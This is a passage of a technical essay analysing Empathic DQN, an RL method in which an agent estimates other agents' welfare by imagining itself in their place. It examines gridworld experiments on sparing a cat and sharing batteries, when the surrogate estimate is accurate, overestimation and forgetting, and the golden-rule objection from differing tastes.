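It also matters whether harmed agents stay in the average. Suppose two cats have surrogate values of 10 and 8. If the robot harms the second and the program stops counting it, the average rises from 9 to 10. Average utilitarianism faces the same objection in population ethics, because it seems to imply that removing people whose lives are worse than average would be an improvement.

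With the minimum, the size of the group makes no difference, but the worst-off agent determines how strongly everyone is protected. If one cat's place is worth 2 and all the others are worth 8, harming any of them lowers the minimum from 2 to 0, so the threshold is 0.47 for all. After the robot has harmed one cat, the minimum is already 0, so harming the rest adds no further penalty. If the program instead stops counting harmed cats, the robot can raise the minimum by removing the cat that is worst off. Network errors can also distort the minimum, because one swapped state with a badly underestimated value can determine the result even when the estimates for everyone else are accurate.

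Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the choice with several agents who take turns playing with a doll. Each has its own entrance to the grid and loses a point for every step. When the learning agent maximizes the average value for the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. When it maximizes the lowest value, it places the doll so that the longest walk among them is as short as possible. In another version, the learning agent loses reward for making any agent worse off but gains none for making one better off. It then leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would harm one of the others.

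This last version resembles the silver rule, which Bussmann and colleagues mention as an alternative to the golden rule: "Do not do unto others as you would not have them do unto you." They suggest implementing it by empathizing only with negative rewards. That would not protect the cat in their experiment, where the robot never receives a negative reward and the only harm is the loss of positive ones. Measuring losses against the starting situation, as Alamdari and colleagues do, would count this harm.

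Another option is a compromise between the average and the minimum, such as the generalized Gini function, which counts everyone but gives more weight to those who are worse off. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) mention this function in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*. In Empathic DQN, it would keep some deterrent after the first harm, because the remaining cats would still count.

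A designer can also give particular agents more weight, which can leave others worse off. In an example from both papers by Alamdari and colleagues, the learning agent, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. Each agent loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if someone walks on the flowers. If the learning agent gives Alice no weight, it walks through them. If it gives her the same weight as itself, it goes around. If it gives her ten times that weight, it also builds a fence, which loses it 50 points, and Bob has to take the longer path too.

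## The two gridworld experiments

The cat and battery experiments take place in two gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into cells. Bussmann and colleagues call them the Coexistence and Sharing environments. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and training used the batch size, memory and exploration schedule given earlier.

In both environments, Bussmann and colleagues compared several values of β, including β = 1, which is ordinary DQN. As a baseline, they also trained a DQN whose reward function they had changed by hand to discourage the harm in question. They ran each method five times and plotted the averages as learning curves. In the text, they describe how the curves compare but give no numbers.

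The curves cover training episodes, when the robot is still exploring. Because ε falls steadily over the first million steps, about half of the robot's actions are random after 500,000 steps. Even at the final ε of 0.01, an episode of 500 steps contains about five random actions, any of which could move the robot into the cat. A robot that had learned not to harm the cat could therefore still harm it occasionally.

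### The robot and the cat

An episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it survives. The more selfish robots learned faster and survived longer, but they also harmed the cat more often. According to Bussmann and colleagues, they survived longer because the cat is the only danger in the room and leaves once harmed. A robot that harms the cat on step 50 is safe for the other 450 steps, whereas a robot that spares it must avoid it until the episode ends. Even a small risk per step adds up. If the chance of being hurt were 1 in 1,000 per step, the robot would complete only 61% of its episodes and last 394 steps on average.

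As β fell, the robot harmed the cat less, survived less well and learned more slowly. The less selfish robots still eventually learned to survive without harming the cat. The paper doesn't analyse why they took longer. One likely reason is that avoiding a cat for 500 steps is harder than removing it once. Another is that the empathic network learns partly from surrogate values, which are unreliable until the self-centred network has learned what is dangerous.

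The measure of harm is the average number of harms per episode. With a single cat that leaves when harmed, this is the share of episodes in which the robot harmed it. The measure depends partly on how long the robot survives, because a robot destroyed on step 20 has had little opportunity to harm anything. Some of the low harm early in training may therefore reflect short episodes. Short episodes cannot explain the later behaviour of robots that both survived and spared the cat, but a count of harms per 1,000 steps would have separated the effect of episode length from the robot's tendency to harm.

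In the baseline, the robot loses 100 points when it harms the cat. This also reduced harm, and the text does not say whether it worked better or worse than a low β. To compare the strength of the two deterrents, one can divide the empathic target by β, which expresses it in the robot's own rewards. If the cat's place is worth V and a harmed cat counts as 0, harming the cat then costs the robot

((1 − β) / β) γV

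With the earlier example values of V = 8 and γ = 0.9, this is 2.4 at β = 0.75, 7.2 at β = 0.5 and 21.6 at β = 0.25. The penalty of 100 is much larger, and no gain could outweigh it because the robot's whole future is worth at most 10. But if γ were 0.99, the cat's place would be worth about 80 in the same example, and the loss from harming the cat at β = 0.5 would be about 79. The paper doesn't give γ, so the two deterrents may have been similar or very different in strength.

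### Sharing batteries

The second room contains nine batteries, each worth 0.1 less to an agent than the last one it collected. A robot that maximizes only its own reward should take as many as it can, including later ones that would have been worth far more to the human.

Bussmann and colleagues measure how fairly the two agents share the batteries with the formula

equality = 2 × min(R_robot, R_human) / (R_robot + R_human)

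where each R is the total reward that agent has collected so far. Equality is 1 when the two totals are the same and 0 when one agent has everything. If the robot collects six batteries and the human three, their rewards are 4.5 and 2.7, so equality is 2 × 2.7 / 7.2 = 0.75. The table gives the values for several ways of dividing all nine.

| Batteries (robot–human) | Robot's reward | Human's reward | Combined reward | Equality |
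|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| 7–2 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 0.56 |
| 6–3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.75 |
| 5–4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 0.92 |
| 3–6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.75 |

Hoarding lowers the combined reward as well as making the division unequal. A robot that takes all nine batteries instead of five gains 1.4 in reward, while the human loses 3.4. Because the two agents have the same diminishing returns, the most equal division also produces the largest combined reward. The experiment therefore can't show whether an empathic robot would favour equality or the larger total when the two conflict.

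The robot collected fewer batteries as β fell. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, where the robot weighs its own benefit and the human's equally. At β = 1 the robot took many of the batteries, and at β = 0.25 it took fewer than the human. The equality score alone doesn't show who collected more, because a 6–3 and a 3–6 division both score 0.75. The paper therefore also plots the number of batteries the robot collects.

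A simplified calculation shows why a low β makes the robot give away too much. Suppose the human immediately collects every battery the robot leaves. At β = 0.5, the robot takes a battery only if it is worth more to the robot than to the human, which leads to a nearly even split. At β = 0.25, the robot's first battery counts for 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.25, and the human's first for 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75. The human's next battery counts for at least 0.25 until the human holds seven, so the robot should leave the first seven. In practice, the robot would leave fewer, because future rewards count for less and the human might not reach the batteries in time.

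The robot calculates the surrogate value as if the human collected batteries as competently as it does, but this human moves at random. The robot may therefore leave a battery that nobody picks up for a long time. This would reduce the combined reward but not necessarily equality, which compares only the batteries the agents have collected. If each agent has collected one battery, equality is a perfect 1 even if seven batteries remain.

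For the Sharing baseline, Bussmann and colleagues multiply the robot's reward by the current equality. The paper does not specify when the program calculates equality, but suppose it does so after each battery is collected. If the human has no batteries, the robot gets no reward for its first one, because equality is 0. If each agent has one battery, the robot's second brings the totals to 1.9 and 1.0. Equality is then 0.69, and the robot receives 0.9 × 0.69 = 0.62.

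This baseline discourages hoarding less strongly than the penalty of 100 discourages harm to the cat, because the robot never loses points for taking a battery and only earns less. If the human has one battery and the robot takes its eighth, the robot still receives about 0.10. But the baseline uses the human's actual rewards, which Empathic DQN never receives. Doing better than this baseline on equality without those rewards would therefore be notable, but it would not show that empathy works better than a well-designed reward function.

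### What the experiments tested

The results show that a robot can learn to avoid a harm that its reward function doesn't penalize. The empathic robot in the Coexistence environment received no penalty for hitting the cat, although it relied on the hand-coded swap.

The surrogate value that the program uses once a harmed cat has left the room may explain much of the result. In the earlier example, the robot's learned knowledge of danger lowers the surrogate value only from 10 to 8, while counting a harmed cat as 0 lowers it from 8 to 0. The self-centred network cannot learn this 0 from experience because an episode ends when the robot is harmed.

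A further control could have separated these effects by giving the robot a fixed bonus for every step the cat was still in the room, with no swap. If that robot spared the cat just as often, the experiment would mainly show the benefit of valuing the cat's continued presence. If the empathic robot also kept a greater distance from the cat, or avoided the particular positions from which it could hurt the cat, this would be better evidence that the swap itself was useful. The paper reports neither this control nor the distances.

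The robot's projected rewards were also bound to match the other agent's, because the same collision rule applies to the robot and the cat, and the same schedule of diminishing returns applies to the robot and the human. Neither environment includes an agent that likes what the robot dislikes, or one that is safe where the robot would be in danger. The experiments therefore don't test the assumption that one agent's rewards are a good guide to another's.

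Bussmann and colleagues also did not report how accurate the surrogate value was. Checking this would have been difficult for the cat, because the paper defines no rewards for the cat to compare with the estimate. For the human, they could have compared the surrogate value with the rewards the human went on to collect. The estimate would probably have been too high for a human who moves at random. A robot can still make the right choice with such an estimate as long as the estimate ranks the human's possible situations correctly, so good behaviour in these tests does not prove that the estimate is accurate.

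Because the other agent moved randomly, it also could not react deliberately to the robot. A real cat might run away, which would make it easier to spare, and a real human might compete for the last battery.

The experiments suggest that an estimate based on the robot's own experience can partly replace a hand-written penalty when the other agent's rewards match the robot's. This is useful if the designer failed to anticipate the harm. Because the hand-written penalty also reduced harm, the experiments do not establish that the estimate is a better deterrent when the designer did anticipate the harm.

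### Reuse and replication

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either experiment. The later work closest to the method has mostly used other tests. In 2022, Senadeera and colleagues compared the agent from their sympathy framework with selfish agents, altruistic agents, and agents that used a constant β. The constant-β agents weigh the two agents' interests much as Empathic DQN does, but they infer the other agent's rewards from its behaviour instead of putting themselves in its place.

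For *EMOTE*, Senadeera and colleagues considered Empathic DQN as one of four existing methods that fitted their setting, but built on their own earlier framework. One reason was that Bussmann and colleagues had assumed that the other agent behaves randomly, so EMOTE could learn nothing from its actions. The environments in *EMOTE* use agents that pursue goals in rooms with doors and buttons.

Tong and colleagues trained a version of Empathic DQN, called "Empathy DQN", as a baseline in their vat gridworlds. The robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vat next to it, which frees a human trapped inside. The human does not move, and two of the six layouts have no human. The robot can learn what being trapped is like by entering a vat itself, so it has relevant experience to draw on when it puts itself in the human's place.

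Empathic DQN reached the goal in all six layouts but rescued the human only in some. It did well in two layouts where the human's vat was close to the shortest path to the goal, and poorly in two where the robot had to make a detour. One of the successes is weak evidence of empathy, because the vat was in the way and ordinary DQN freed the human in 98.7% of episodes just by taking the shortcut. In the other, ordinary DQN smashed about half of the vats but freed the human in only 0.3% of episodes, so Empathic DQN's better performance suggests that the estimate influenced which vat it smashed.

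Tong and colleagues conclude from the failures that the method's capacity for empathy is too weak. The one-step limit of the empathic target could also explain them. As with the cat in the cupboard, the robot receives credit for smashing the vat when it is beside the vat, but none for walking toward it, so it could estimate the human's situation correctly and still never make the detour. Testing the same estimate with a target that passes credit back over several steps would show which explanation is right.

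They also mark Empathic DQN as failing to avoid side effects, because it smashed empty vats to reach the goal sooner. That is a limitation, but it follows from the original proposal's focus on harm to other agents.

This comparison reuses the method in a new setting rather than replicating the 2019 results. Tong and colleagues do not specify the baseline's selfishness weight, or whether they ran the original code or wrote their own. A baseline with a high selfishness weight might refuse even a short detour, so the failures can't be confidently attributed to the method itself.

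## When one's own values are a sound guide to another's

Neither experiment compared the surrogate value with the rewards the other agent later received, but one can work out when the two must agree. The true value of a state *s* to the other agent is the discounted total reward it will receive from there, given how both agents actually behave. The surrogate value is the discounted total reward the learning agent would expect from the swapped state s^emp if it acted optimally for itself.

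### Conditions for an exact estimate

The two values are equal if all of the following hold:

1. Rewards: on every step, the other agent earns what the learning agent would earn on the same step with their places exchanged.
2. Dynamics: the rules of the environment stay the same when the agents exchange labels. If a pair of actions leads from *s* to s′ with some probability, the exchanged pair leads from s^emp to the swapped version of s′ with the same probability.
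3. Discounting and endings: both agents have the same γ, and whatever stops one agent's rewards would also stop the other's after a swap.
4. Behaviour: in the swapped state, each agent acts as its counterpart does in the original state.
5. Accuracy: the self-centred network's estimate is correct in the swapped state.

If each agent in the swapped state acts as its counterpart did in the original state, the rewards on the first step match. The next states are also swapped versions of each other, so the same holds for every later step. The discounted totals are therefore equal, and an accurate network outputs that total.

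The behaviour condition is more demanding than it looks. The self-centred network's estimate of a place's value is based on an occupant that acts selfishly and well, next to a neighbour that behaves as the other agent did during training. The estimate is therefore exact if both agents pursue their own interests perfectly. Game theorists would call this a symmetric equilibrium, in which both agents follow the same policy and neither could do better by changing its own. But a robot with β below 1 stops behaving selfishly as soon as its concern for the other agent changes a decision, so Empathic DQN tends to break one of the conditions for its own accuracy whenever it has an effect.

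The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the robot and the cat are at opposite ends of a large room, the robot's behaviour hardly affects the cat, and the estimate can be nearly right even though the two behave differently.

Similar conditions appear in research on symmetric Markov games. A Markov game extends reinforcement learning to several agents, where the next state and each agent's reward depend on all the agents' actions. *Kant-Q* (2026), which presents a learning algorithm for symmetric Markov games, calls a game symmetric if the players are interchangeable in every state and share one discount factor. This definition keeps the state fixed while the players swap roles, which suits a state such as the number of fish left in a shared lake. When the state includes each agent's position, as it does for the robot and the cat, swapping roles has to change the state too.

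*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) covers the case where exchanging two agents' entries in the state leaves the rewards and dynamics unchanged. There is then an optimal joint policy in which one agent does in the original state what the other does in the swapped state. The two agents can share a single policy if each also sees after the swap what the other saw before it. Empathic DQN tries to meet this requirement by redrawing the field of view.

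*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, in systems with many identical components, exchanging the components in both the states and the policy exchanges their values. Empathic DQN exchanges only the positions, then evaluates the resulting state with the robot still acting like a robot and the cat like a cat.

*ESP* (2023) defines symmetry for teams of agents that share one reward, so a swap between agents leaves the team's reward unchanged. If the agents have separate rewards, a swap instead gives each agent the value the other had. *ESP* also notes that symmetry is common in practical tasks but often takes effort to identify.

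### The cat experiment against the conditions

The collision rule in the cat experiment is symmetric because it depends only on the two agents' positions, and both agents have the same five moves. The paper gives the cat no rewards, so the reward condition holds only if one assumes that the cat gains 1 for every step it remains unharmed and discounts future rewards as the robot does.

The victim of a collision earns nothing more, whether it is the cat or the robot. The rules differ for the survivor, because the episode continues after harm to the cat but ends after harm to the robot. When the robot is harmed, the surrogate value therefore includes a safe future for the cat that the simulation never runs. This matters little to a designer who thinks of the cat's life as continuing after the episode.

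The behaviour condition clearly fails, so the estimate is too high where the robot could dodge and the wandering cat would not, and too low where the real robot is less dangerous than a cat moving at random. In the earlier example, the place below the robot had a surrogate value of 8. If the robot has learned never to step on the cat, that place is really worth 10 to the cat.

### Why an inexact estimate can still be good enough

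The robots with a low β still learned to spare the cat. An agent can choose the best action even if every value it computes is wrong, as long as that action gets the highest value.

Assume that the robot's own Q-values are correct and that the empathic network has learned its targets. Let J(a) be the weighted objective with the other agent's true value in place of the surrogate:

J(a) = β Q(s, a) + (1 − β) γ E[V_other(s′)]

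Here V_other is the true value to the other agent, and the average is over the states that action *a* may lead to. Let e(a) be the average error after action *a*, meaning the surrogate value minus the true value. The empathic network then ranks actions by

J(a) + (1 − β) γ e(a)

If the error is the same for every action, it cancels when the actions are compared. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, surrogate values of 8 and 10 gave targets of 8.6 for staying above the cat and 9.5 for stepping away. If the cat's true values were 5 and 7, the correct targets would be 7.25 and 8.15. The target for stepping away is higher by 0.9 in both cases.

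When the errors differ, they limit how much the robot can lose. Let a* be the action that is really best and â the one the robot chooses. The robot chose â because it ranked at least as high, so

J(â) + (1 − β) γ e(â) ≥ J(a*) + (1 − β) γ e(a*)

Rearranging gives

J(a*) − J(â) ≤ (1 − β) γ [e(â) − e(a*)] ≤ (1 − β) γ (max e − min e)

The loss is at most (1 − β)γ times the gap between the largest and smallest errors across the available actions.

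For example, suppose staying is worth 10 to the robot and leaving 9.8. The cat cannot dodge, so its true values are 8 if the robot stays and 10 if the robot leaves. The robot could have dodged, so its surrogate values are 9.9 and 10. It computes 9.455 for staying and 9.4 for leaving, so it stays. The correct values are 8.6 and 9.4, so it loses 0.8. The errors in the surrogate values are 1.9 and 0, so the bound on the loss is 0.45 × 1.9 = 0.855.

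With γ = 0.9, the factor that multiplies the spread is 0.09 at β = 0.9 and 0.675 at β = 0.25. A bad estimate can therefore do more damage in a less selfish agent. The bound covers one decision and takes the algorithm's own objective as given, so it does not account for the missing immediate reward or the one-step limit.

Some errors that could change a decision do little harm, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains for ordinary Q-learning. If one action is better by much more than the error, the agent will usually still choose it. If the actions are almost equally good, choosing the wrong one matters little. The harm comes when the difference between them is about as large as the error, and it can get worse when errors spread from state to state.

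Errors cancel less easily in Empathic DQN than in an ordinary DQN. An agent's preferences would not change if all its values were uniformly too high, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. An ordinary DQN compares actions within a single state, so the error only needs to be uniform within that state. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) splits the error of a Q-value into a part that all actions in a state share and a part specific to each action. Empathic DQN compares different swapped states, because each action by the robot leaves the two agents in a different arrangement. An error that all actions share in one swapped state therefore affects the decision unless the other swapped states have the same error.

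A constant error does not cancel when the choice is whether to harm the cat. Suppose that the program correctly gives a harmed cat a value of 0 but undervalues every living cat by 3, so that a place worth 8 is valued at 5. If the robot gains 2 by harming the cat, it should spare the cat at any β below 0.78, but the error lowers that threshold to 0.69, so a robot with β = 0.75 would harm the cat when it should not. The robot would still rank the cat's situations correctly, but when it has something to gain, it also needs an accurate estimate of how much worse one situation is than another.

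Researchers can measure ranking directly. *RankQ* (2026) trains a value network partly on the order of actions and reports how often it rates successful actions above several kinds of worse ones. In a robotic cube-stacking task, the network trained only with ordinary value updates ranked actions least accurately. A comparable test of Empathic DQN would count how often the surrogate values put two outcomes in the same order as the other agent's later rewards. This count would reveal more about Empathic DQN's decisions than the average error would.

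### Situations the agent has not experienced

Even with perfect symmetry, the self-centred network has to be accurate in the swapped state, and it can learn about that state only if the robot itself enters an equivalent one.

*Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (Wang, 2026) presents a method that estimates each Q-value as a weighted average of targets recorded at visited states and actions, with more weight on nearby ones. The value of an unvisited state therefore comes from visited ones. A deep network has no such explicit formula, but it also has to extend what it learned elsewhere. If a robot has only walked on dry floor, its estimate for a cat in a pool of water will be based on its experience of dry floor. The robot can't judge how bad drowning is, or any other harm that it hasn't suffered and that is unlike any it has.

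*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists rarely visited states as a separate source of error when an agent moves to new conditions. Its analysis treats predictions for states missing from training as arbitrary. One remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, which makes new situations more likely to resemble familiar ones but can also hide important differences.

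In the cat experiment, the network has only 25 possible inputs, because the robot is always at the centre of its 25-cell view and the cat is either in one of the other 24 cells or out of view. Early in training, when most moves are random, the robot should encounter every input many times. It only needs to have been in the same position relative to a cat, not in the cat's exact spot.

The battery experiment has far more inputs. Four batteries can lie in the 24 surrounding cells in 10,626 ways, and the two agents' battery counts multiply that number. Some swapped states must also be rare. When the robot holds six batteries and the human none, the robot has to estimate the value of being an agent with no batteries next to one with six. It could have experienced this state only if a human moving at random had collected six batteries before the robot found any.

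### Avoidance and forgetting

The robot also gets less of the relevant experience as it becomes competent. Once it has learned the collision rule, it avoids standing below or to the left of the cat. But when it stands safely above the cat, the swapped state puts it below a cat, so the program needs a value for a position the robot avoids. A considerate robot keeps away from the cat altogether and collects even less evidence about close encounters.

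*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied how ordinary DQNs return to catastrophes they had learned to avoid. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, new experience gradually replaces the old examples of it in replay memory. The network then forgets the danger, and the agent repeats the mistake. Large penalties don't prevent this, because they leave the memory along with the examples. Keeping all past experience doesn't solve it either, since the dangerous states become a vanishing share of the training data. The failure occurred even in a toy problem with two actions and a state consisting of a single number.

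Bussmann and colleagues keep the last 500,000 steps in memory, or 1,000 full episodes. If the cat hurt the robot in one episode out of a hundred, the memory would contain about 10 such collisions, and a random batch of 32 steps would include one about once in 1,560 batches. Collisions were probably more common than this for much of training in their experiments, because the robot made random moves, but they could become this rare for a longer-lived robot.

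An ordinary DQN that forgets a danger eventually gets hurt and relearns it. In Empathic DQN, forgetting also raises the surrogate value of dangerous places, which weakens the cat's protection. Harm to the cat does not correct the error, because the self-centred network learns only from what happens to the robot.

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, drawn from separate memories, so that safe examples do not crowd out the dangerous ones. The program subtracts a multiple of this probability from the DQN's target. In the Atari game Asteroids, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, the modified agent scored higher and had fewer catastrophes. One could also evaluate such a network in the swapped state, to keep the memory of danger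 available to the empathic estimate. The network would still need some examples of the harm to learn from.

### Overestimation

Unfamiliar states are harder to value, and DQNs also tend to value them too highly. This is because the surrogate value is the maximum of several estimates, so it is likely to be one that errs upwards. If five actions are all worth the same and the errors in their estimates are uniformly random between −1 and 1, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.67 on average, according to a formula from van Hasselt and colleagues.

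This bias would do no harm if it were the same everywhere, but van Hasselt and colleagues show in a constructed example that estimates err more where the samples are further apart. Suppose the errors range over ±1 in a safe, familiar place worth 10 and over ±3 in a dangerous, unfamiliar one worth 8. The average estimates are then 10.67 and 10, so the bias makes the cat's dangerous position look better than it is and shrinks the safe place's advantage from 2 to 0.67.

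Training propagates such errors because each target includes the maximum value from the next state. In six Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's estimates consistently ended up higher than the rewards its policy earned. In the two games with the most extreme overestimation, scores fell when it began. Their solution, Double DQN, picks the best next action with the current network and takes that action's value from the target network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this cut overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 across 49 Atari games. Empathic DQN appeared four years after Double DQN but uses the plain maximum for both the robot's own target and the surrogate value.

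Double DQN does not remove overestimation bias, because its target network is a delayed copy of the network whose choices it evaluates. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) train two value functions on different batches and use each to evaluate the other's choices. Their method outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and reduced overestimation further. However, they measured overestimation in states the agents visited during play, so the improvement may not carry over to swapped states, which the robot may never visit.

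A low training error does not rule out the problem either. According to the same survey, a network can reach almost zero training loss and still be arbitrarily wrong over the full range of states. If every value is too high by a constant C, each target is too high by γC, and the training error reflects only the difference, (1 − γ)C. With γ = 0.99, a shift of 10 points appears as an error of 0.1.

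### Learning from someone else's experience

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) describes a related problem called extrapolation error, in which a network gives unrealistic values to actions missing from its data. In one experiment, two agents trained at the same time on identical data from a simulated hopping robot, but only one chose the actions. Both agents used an actor-critic relative of DQN designed for continuous actions. The agent that didn't choose the actions performed much worse, and its value estimates diverged.

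The difference is whether the agent can test its own estimates. An agent that overvalues an unfamiliar action tries it, gets less reward than it predicted, and corrects the estimate. An agent that only receives data never makes that correction because it can't try the action. The surrogate value has the same weakness. If the robot overvalues a place for the cat, it has a reason to leave the cat there but no reason to go there itself, so the error can persist while the robot's own behaviour looks competent.

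*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Across 31 tasks, it compared agents that gathered their own data with agents that learned from a recording of that data. One version followed the "tandem" design of *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where both agents train on the same batches in the same order and differ only in their initial weights. The agents that learned from recordings generally did worse because they entered states that the data barely covered. In a maze, the cells on the active agent's final route appeared a median of 650 times in the training data, compared with 37 for those on the tandem agent's route. Adding data from exploration reduced the drop in performance, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough.

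### A reward for visiting the other agent's situation

Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the robot could get the missing experience if the program gave it an extra reward for reaching states similar to the stored swapped states, particularly ones it has not yet experienced. They did not test the idea. They also suggest that the extra reward could help the robot with its own task when rewards are rare, since a place that others often visit may be worth exploring. The robot could then use a learned model of its own rewards to choose the most promising places, such as a remote corner where the human has found many batteries.

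The results of Chen and colleagues make it plausible that the extra reward would improve the estimates. They recommend collecting data with a mixture of task and exploration rewards. They also found that an agent that sought new data when its model's errors were high matched the active agent after interactions amounting to only 6% of its recorded data.

The extra reward would have to stay out of the self-centred network's training. Otherwise that network would learn to value the cat's place for its novelty, and the surrogate value would rise for a reason unrelated to the cat's welfare. Q-learning allows this because the program can use the extra reward to decide where the robot goes and still compute the self-centred targets from the original reward. The robot would also have to keep visiting, or the network could forget what it learned from the visits.

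More seriously, the robot would have to experience the harms it is supposed to prevent. It can only learn how bad it is to be under a cat that steps down by being hit, which is harmless in a gridworld but could destroy a physical robot. A designer could limit the bonus to situations that are safe to try, but the estimate would then remain untested for the most serious harms. Practising in a simulator would avoid the damage, but the simulator would have to reproduce the harm realistically. More experience also cannot correct an estimate that is wrong because the other agent has different goals or abilities, since visiting a place only teaches the robot what it is like for a robot.

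## When the other agent has different goals

Bussmann and colleagues mention a robot that, unlike a cat, earns reward for plugging itself into a wall. Suppose such a robot is carrying a cat and can put it down beside a charger or a bowl of food. Either action is worth 5 to the robot. The self-centred network has learned that a place at the charger is worth 10 and one at the bowl is worth 0, so these are the surrogate values. The cat's true values are 0 at the charger and 10 at the bowl.

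With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the empathic scores are:

- charger: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.0
- food: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0 = 2.5

Using the cat's true values, the charger would score 2.5 and the food 7.0, so the robot loses 4.5 by choosing the charger. More experience would not help, because the estimates are already correct for a robot. The errors are +10 for one action and −10 for the other, so they don't cancel when the robot compares the two actions, as equal errors would.

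A designer who sees the cat doing badly might conclude that the robot is too selfish and lower β to 0.25. The scores then become 8.0 for the charger and 1.25 for the food, and the loss grows to 6.75. An ordinary DQN would score the two actions equally, and if it broke the tie at random, it would feed the cat half the time.

Lowering β also increases how much of its own reward the robot will give up to act on its mistake. To leave the cat at the charger, it would give up to 9 points at β = 0.5 and up to 27 at β = 0.25. Both agents would then be worse off than if the robot had ignored the cat.

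### Irrelevant, different and opposed goals

If the cat is equally content at the charger and on the bare floor, the robot may still give up 9 points to leave the cat at the charger, but this does the cat no harm. A more serious problem arises when the cat needs something the robot hasn't learned to value. If food has never earned the robot a reward, being near food doesn't raise the surrogate value, so the robot has no reason to let a hungry cat reach its bowl.

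Often the two agents' goals differ but overlap. Suppose the charger is at the top of a staircase. To the robot, that spot is worth 10 for the power and −6 for the risk of falling, or 4 in total, while the bare floor is worth 0. If falling is just as bad for the cat, which has no use for the charger, the spot is worth −6 to the cat. The robot has learned how bad falling is, but it still leaves the cat there because its Q-value combines all rewards into one number, and the charger outweighs the risk of falling.

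Goals are opposed when one agent benefits from what harms the other. If water destroys the robot, the self-centred network gives a pond a very low value, and a robot that gives weight to a duck will try to keep it out of the water. Limiting β to between 0 and 1 does not prevent this, because the estimate has the wrong sign. The same problem occurs with the charger and the food bowl, although the charger does not harm the cat. For both outcomes, the cat's true value is 10 minus the surrogate value, so the outcome with the higher surrogate value is worse for the cat.

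Agents can compete even when they have the same goal. If two agents both want the last battery, the swap can correctly estimate what the battery is worth to the other agent.

### A difference of scale

Two agents may also want the same things with different intensity. A battery might be worth 1.0 to the robot but only a third of that to a human who has a drawer full of them at home. If the surrogate value is always *k* times the true value, the robot weighs its own value by β and the other agent's true value by (1 − β)k. Dividing both weights by their sum doesn't change which action scores highest, and it gives the robot an effective selfishness weight of

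β / (β + (1 − β) k)

With β = 0.5 and k = 3, the robot's effective weight on itself is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The designer intended equal weights, but the robot gives the human three times as much weight as itself. If the robot instead underestimates the human's values by a factor of three, its effective weight on itself is 0.75.

This mismatch is milder than the others because the surrogate values still rank the human's situations correctly. The robot never steers the human toward something unwanted, but it gives up too much or too little of its own reward. A designer who knows *k* can compensate. With *k* = 3, setting β to 0.75 restores equal weights.

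Finding *k* is harder. Multiplying all the robot's rewards by ten would not change it, because the surrogate value would grow by the same factor as the robot's own value. But *k* compares how much the same place matters to two different agents, which requires a common unit. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) explains that we can add different people's utilities, the numbers that express how well off they are, only if they have the same unit. The zero points don't have to match for a sum, but they do for a rule that favours the worst-off person, because we need to know who that is.

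### Tastes differ

The charger example is a version of an old objection to the golden rule. In *Maxims for Revolutionists*, the playwright George Bernard Shaw advised against treating others as you would like to be treated, because "Their tastes may not be the same." The philosopher Alan Tapper, in *What Is Wrong with the Golden Rule?*, calls this the objection from diverse values. In its crude form, the objection is that the rule requires a host who likes broccoli to serve it to guests who dislike it. Tapper replies that the objection could defeat the rule entirely only if people shared no values.

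An appeal to the golden rule can work without information about other people's tastes. *Understanding the Golden Rule*, an online course developed with the philosopher Harry Gensler, gives the example of President Kennedy's 1963 speech against segregation. Kennedy asked white Americans to imagine being unable to vote, attend the best public schools or eat at most public restaurants because of their skin colour. They could judge this treatment by their own desires because Black Americans shared those desires.

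For cases where tastes differ, Gensler reformulates the rule as "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same situation." The situation includes the other person's likes and dislikes. The host must imagine being a guest who dislikes broccoli, and in that situation the host would not consent to being served it. The course stresses that this requires a vivid imagination and knowledge of how one's actions affect others.

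According to Tapper, Gensler's version allows us to refuse an unreasonable request if we are willing for others to refuse us in similar circumstances. Gensler calls the misreading that we must do whatever others want the Doormat Fallacy. McCullough (2019), in *The Golden Rule*, makes the related point that a judge need not release mass murderers, because she also has to consider the law-abiding people who want them locked up. Knowing what someone wants does not determine how much weight to give it, and in Empathic DQN that weight is set by β.

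Empathic DQN does not meet Gensler's condition, because it exchanges the agents' positions but not their desires. To exchange the desires too, the program could train another network on the steps in the replay memory, replacing the robot's reward on each step with the reward the cat would have received in its place. If the memory included visits to both the charger and the food, this network would value the charger at 0 and the food at 10. Q-learning permits this, but the program would need the cat's reward function, and Empathic DQN was designed for cases where nobody knows it.

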